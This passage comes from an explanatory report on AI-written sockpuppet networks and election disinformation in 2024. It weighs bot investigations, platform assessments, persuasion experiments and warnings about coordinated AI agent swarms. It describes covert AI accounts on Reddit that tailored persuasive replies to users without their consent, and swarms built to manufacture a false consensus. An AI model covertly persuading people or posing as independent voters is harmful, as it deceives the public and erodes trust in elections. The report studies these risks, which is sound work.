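According to Global Witness, seven of the ten accounts promoted Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage. The search method makes this number hard to interpret. Early in the investigation, Global Witness noticed that many accounts on its shortlist of possible bots used #labourlosing, so it added that hashtag to its search. Five of the final ten accounts came from the hashtag search, and all five supported Reform. A search using a different party's slogans might have found different heavy posters.

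Global Witness estimated that people had seen the posts 150 million times. It says a tool called Information Tracer helped with its analysis, but it does not explain how it estimated the views or whether they include views of other people's posts that the ten accounts had reposted. Including those views could greatly inflate the total, because X displays the original post's view count on a repost. If a little-known account reposts a post that already has a million views, a simple total would credit that account with a million views.

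The estimate of 150 million views averages 2,500 per post, about 65 times the average for the PromptPasta replies. Such a high average for accounts of this kind is easier to explain if the total includes the audiences of the people they reposted. In that case, most of the views would have occurred without the ten accounts. Without knowing how the estimate was made, readers cannot use it to measure the accounts' reach.

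Global Witness also did not show that a language model had written anything, and an account that almost always reposts other people's words has little need for one. Global Witness mentioned generative AI only as something likely to make the problem worse.

### Real voters accused of being bots

The BBC contacted the people behind suspicious accounts. Its reporter had created 24 fictional voters, with private profiles that posted nothing, to see what social media platforms recommended to different kinds of people. Comments such as "Vote Reform UK" kept appearing in the fictional voters' feeds. BBC's *Bot or not* describes more than 50 profiles on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that supported Reform and showed signs of being fake, such as anonymous names, no apparent friends and repetitive phrases.

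Some of the accounts belonged to real voters. One, whose username was almost all digits, was run by Martin, who told the reporter by phone from London that he was going to vote for the first time. Matt, a 46-year-old welder from Bury, had no profile picture and no posts of his own, only comments on other people's videos. Several other people told the BBC they were just sharing their views, and some provided evidence of their identity. Martin's username and Matt's missing picture are warning signs on the Global Witness list, although neither man was among the group's ten suspects.

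Real supporters can also sound coordinated without anyone directing them. Matt said that seeing comments like his own showed him and others that they were not alone in their views. People encouraged by a slogan in this way may well repeat it.

Other operators could not or would not prove who they were. An account called GenZbloomer had posted messages supporting Reform every couple of hours since the start of the campaign. Its operator gave the BBC a British mobile number but never answered a call. The operator also claimed to live in "the Annesley England area" and to work with Reform, which denied any connection. The operator then appeared to block the reporter, and X later suspended the account. Some users suspected a foreigner because of phrases such as "make an article", while others thought the account was a parody. The clumsy English is at most weak evidence that a language model did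 not write the posts, since models usually produce more fluent text.

Many of the 50 accounts never replied, and the BBC does not say how many it verified. It therefore proved that some accusations were false, but could not establish what share of the accounts were fake. The reporter did not find accounts posting for other parties in the same way. Some of the profiles seemed to be based abroad and had posted about American politics or animal cruelty before they switched to Reform.

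After the vote, the BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected* suggested that the accounts that remained suspicious might belong to supporters hiding their identities, trolls trying to embarrass Reform, spammers building an audience, or a hostile state. Social media companies had removed some of the accounts, and Reform said it had reported others. None of this established that an AI model had written the comments.

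The same article describes real people using AI to deceive voters. Hours before polling stations opened, a fake recording of the Labour politician Wes Streeting swearing at a member of the public spread on X and gained more than a million views. A group of left-leaning activists promoted it by replying to one another, staging the kind of conversation that bot operators try to simulate. One asked whether the recording was real, and another claimed to have made it.

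Social media users suspected candidates, as well as voters, of being AI creations. Mark Matlock, who stood for Reform in the London constituency of Clapham and Brixton Hill and came fifth, came under suspicion after he edited his campaign photograph, adding a tie among other changes, and missed the count because he had pneumonia. He was real, and the BBC's *Reform fake candidates conspiracy theories debunked* found no evidence that any of the party's candidates were fake. Reform had been short of candidates and had recruited friends, relatives and office workers at the last minute. One election agent had never met his candidate and did not know his occupation, but had spoken to him briefly and was sure he was real.

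## How much effect the networks had

The companies and researchers who tracked AI during the 2024 elections mostly concluded that it had little effect. By October, OpenAI had disrupted four networks that posted about elections: Storm-2035, A2Z, an Israeli company's network that commented on the Indian election, and a group of ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda. Only the Rwandan network dealt exclusively with an election. OpenAI placed all four in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale and saw none of them go viral or build a lasting audience.

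This verdict covers only operators that OpenAI caught using its models. OpenAI's ratings do not include the Clemson network, which had switched to Dolphin by the time it was posting most heavily.

In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called any impact of generative AI "modest and limited in scope". He reported that during the year's major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms. Because this figure leaves out posts that fact-checkers did not rate, it is, like the European fact-checking figure, a poor guide to fake voters, who mostly post opinions.

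Meta also removed about 20 new covert influence operations in 2024. Clegg wrote that most of the networks Meta had disrupted struggled to build authentic audiences, but that several operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. Most of the known networks posing as American voters worked on X, where Meta has no data.

The broadest independent assessment comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In January 2025 its researcher Sam Stockwell summarised the findings for a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. He reported "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two reasons. AI produced little of the misleading material in circulation compared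 with other sources, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. The people who consumed deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) also often agreed with them already.

CETaS found more viral AI disinformation in the United States than in the earlier elections, though still a moderate amount. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes how CETaS tracked three prominent American deepfakes. People did most of the spreading, and the ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans and showed no signs of being bots. In a survey cited in the summary, 48 per cent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds. CETaS thought the fakes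 were more likely to have hardened existing views.

### What the counts leave out

CETaS counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Counting viral items makes sense for the fake recording of Wes Streeting, which a million people may have heard, but it works badly for a network of replies. The Clemson network's typical post had several dozen views, so the network could have run for years without adding to the count.

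*AI disinformation* (2024), CETaS's analysis of the British election in The Strategist, reports that most of the bot activity was "astroturfing", in which automated accounts post thousands of comments to make a policy or candidate look popular. CETaS treated this as an older threat and contrasted it with generative AI, but the two overlap because AI bot networks astroturf with comments written by a language model.

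The centre's evidence on British bots is also weaker than its wording suggests. Stockwell told the committee that domestic users had used "fake bot accounts" to amplify their preferred party, and he cited BBC reporting among his sources. But the BBC had found real voters behind some of the suspicious accounts and could not establish who ran many of the others.

Another problem with all of these assessments is that investigators find the networks that make mistakes, so the known networks are probably clumsier than average. An operator who ran an open-weight model and read each reply before posting it would have left no prompt leaks and given investigators much less evidence. Popular accounts attract scrutiny, though, and an operator who wants to stay hidden has some reason to stay small, so this does not mean that a large and persuasive network went unnoticed.

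Likes and reposts have a different weakness as evidence because they miss effects on people who read posts without reacting. Someone who reads mostly hostile replies under a senator's posts every evening might like none of them and still support the same candidate, but come to believe that most people in her state have turned against the senator. That belief might affect whether she volunteers, argues with her neighbours or votes. To detect this effect, researchers would need to know which replies she saw and ask her what she thinks other people believe. Platforms hold the data on which replies she saw. In UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), Stockwell was reassured by the lack of evidence that AI had changed a result, but said that researchers urgently needed better access to platform data.

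### The study of Russia's 2016 campaign

Researchers have come closest to measuring this for the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a panel of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016, during the campaign, and after the election, when it asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts of every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

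The researchers estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the vote. But 1 per cent of the panel, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to favour Trump. In the last month, the average panel member's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

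Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after on eight issues, political ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, and their vote. They found no meaningful relationship between any of these and the number of Russian posts in a person's feed. For the vote, their central estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

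That interval is narrow enough to rule out a large swing but not a small one, and Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 points. The study was also observational, so people with many Russian posts in their feeds may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not correct for. They also may not have seen every post that appeared in their feeds.

The smaller reach of the 2024 Clemson network still supports the sceptics. Twitter told Congress that people had viewed Russian posts 288 million times in two and a half months, at least 36 times the rough estimate of 4 to 8 million views for the Clemson network over a much longer period. If the Russian campaign had no detectable effect on voters' opinions, a much smaller one probably did not change many votes.

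By election day in 2016, 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure to Russian posts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. The 2024 networks instead mainly replied to other people's posts. Repeating the 2016 method today would miss most of those replies, because it collects the posts of followed accounts.

### What persuasion experiments can add

Experiments show that language models can change political opinions when people pay attention. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group, and 15.2 points if they had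 disagreed at the start. In one of the study's three experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a message written by the model GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive than one by GPT-4.5, which implies that a message alone still moved opinion by about 7 points. The fact that the networks rarely held conversations is therefore not enough reason to dismiss them. An operator also would not need the best commercial model. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, and raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

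Shifts in support for a presidential candidate were smaller. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments during the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, which found larger effects than video advertisements usually have. Before the American vote, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for either Trump or Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a shift of nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation, while Scientific American quotes a description of the shift as "a couple of percentage points". The higher figure may refer to people who initially favored the other candidate, since the effect was stronger among them.

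The conditions in these experiments were very different from reading a one-line reply from a stranger. The British participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

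The way the models persuaded people is a better reason for doubt. The British researchers tested eight strategies, and the most effective was to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, whether or not the claim was accurate. A short reply has room for only one or two such claims, and most of the Clemson network's replies contained only opinion.

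However, these experiments tested how well one open advocate argues. A sockpuppet network hides the advocate behind dozens of apparently unconnected people who repeat the same view for months, which might be less persuasive than a good conversation or persuasive in a different way.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a closer comparison, a discontinued field experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Over four months, 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. The experiment used a model to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailor replies to them, without their informed consent. The paper analyses the tactics in those comments, such as claiming a social identity to gain authority, but does not measure how many readers they persuaded. Persuading people is easier on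 ChangeMyView than in an election thread, because those who start discussions there have asked for counterarguments. The tailoring may also have mattered less than it sounds, because personalising the argument in the British experiments added less than half a point on average.

### Harm through suspicion

Networks might do more damage through the suspicion they create than through what their accounts post. The most widely shared case in OpenAI's October 2024 report was a hoax. On 18 June, during an argument on X, an account posted a fake error message that made it look like a Russian troll that had run out of ChatGPT credit. The message included an instruction, written in Russian, to argue in English in support of the Trump administration.

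OpenAI found that the message's supposed computer code was invalid and misnamed the model, and that someone had apparently written it by hand. The same person, probably in the United States, had earlier used ChatGPT to write real replies for the account. The replies were arguments about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat, and the main instruction to the model was to be argumentative.

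A screenshot of the original hoax post shows five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, reached LinkedIn and Reddit, and prompted questions from journalists. Many people who shared it presumably thought they were exposing a propagandist. OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category 3, higher than any election network it had disrupted.

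OpenAI measured how far the hoax spread but not whether it made anyone less trusting, so the harm it did is unclear. OpenAI thought the hoax appealed to people partly because they believed Russian trolls are "sometimes laughably inept", and it is not clear that people who laughed at the trolls lost faith in elections.

The harm to individuals is easier to see. According to Stockwell, the Reform candidate Mark Matlock received online abuse after social media users took him for an AI creation. Gilbert + Tobin reports that some people in the United States claimed Joe Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was fake, citing the colour of his skin as proof. CETaS also recorded confusion among British voters about which election material was real. All of this could happen without a working bot network, because the public had heard so much about them.

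Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Some operators seem to understand this. Storm-2035, for example, tried to present its own exposure as proof of impact. Investigators therefore face a difficult choice, because exposing a network warns its targets but also advertises it. Reporting the network's views and likes along with its number of accounts at least makes its impact harder to exaggerate.

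### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the next generation of networks could be much more effective. The agents in a malicious swarm would coordinate and adapt by themselves, have persistent identities and memories, vary their wording and work across platforms. Such a swarm could run vast numbers of small tests and spread whichever message worked best.

The main danger the paper describes is a false consensus. People judge what to believe partly by what others around them seem to believe, often more than by evidence, so many apparently independent voices can persuade people more than one good argument. The paper also predicts false accusations, because users may mistake real people for bots and opponents may use the charge to discredit them. Some bot operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

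They present these harms as conditional and name several things that could limit them, including growing scepticism, a return to professional journalism and the platforms' interest in keeping users. Other researchers are more doubtful about the whole argument. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, because mass persuasion is hard, target audiences are difficult to reach and tailoring messages to individuals achieves little.

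The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A false consensus does not depend on any single message being persuasive, so evidence that campaign messages have small effects does not settle whether a false consensus would work. The difficulty of reaching an audience does make it less likely to work. A thousand personas can make an opinion look popular only to people who see them, and making text cheaper to produce does not solve that problem. A swarm would have to get its accounts into conversations that people already follow, which the reply networks of 2024 did only on a small scale.

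Those networks had few of the other features of a swarm. The Clemson accounts never answered anyone, and PromptPasta's accounts contradicted themselves from one day to the next. Their small audiences are good evidence that simple automated replies reached few people in 2024, but much weaker evidence about how many people agents that remember, adapt and hold a conversation would reach.

Evidence that has emerged since then points more to the networks' persistence than to a large gain in ability. For the elections of 2025, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) concentrated on financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation. The two Chinese networks that researchers described in 2026, the one resembling Green Cicada and Spamouflage, used much the same methods as in 2024. The Spamouflage accounts questioned the integrity of the American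 midterms in an attempt to spread exactly the distrust that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear, but the discovery of these accounts does not show whether any voter believed them.
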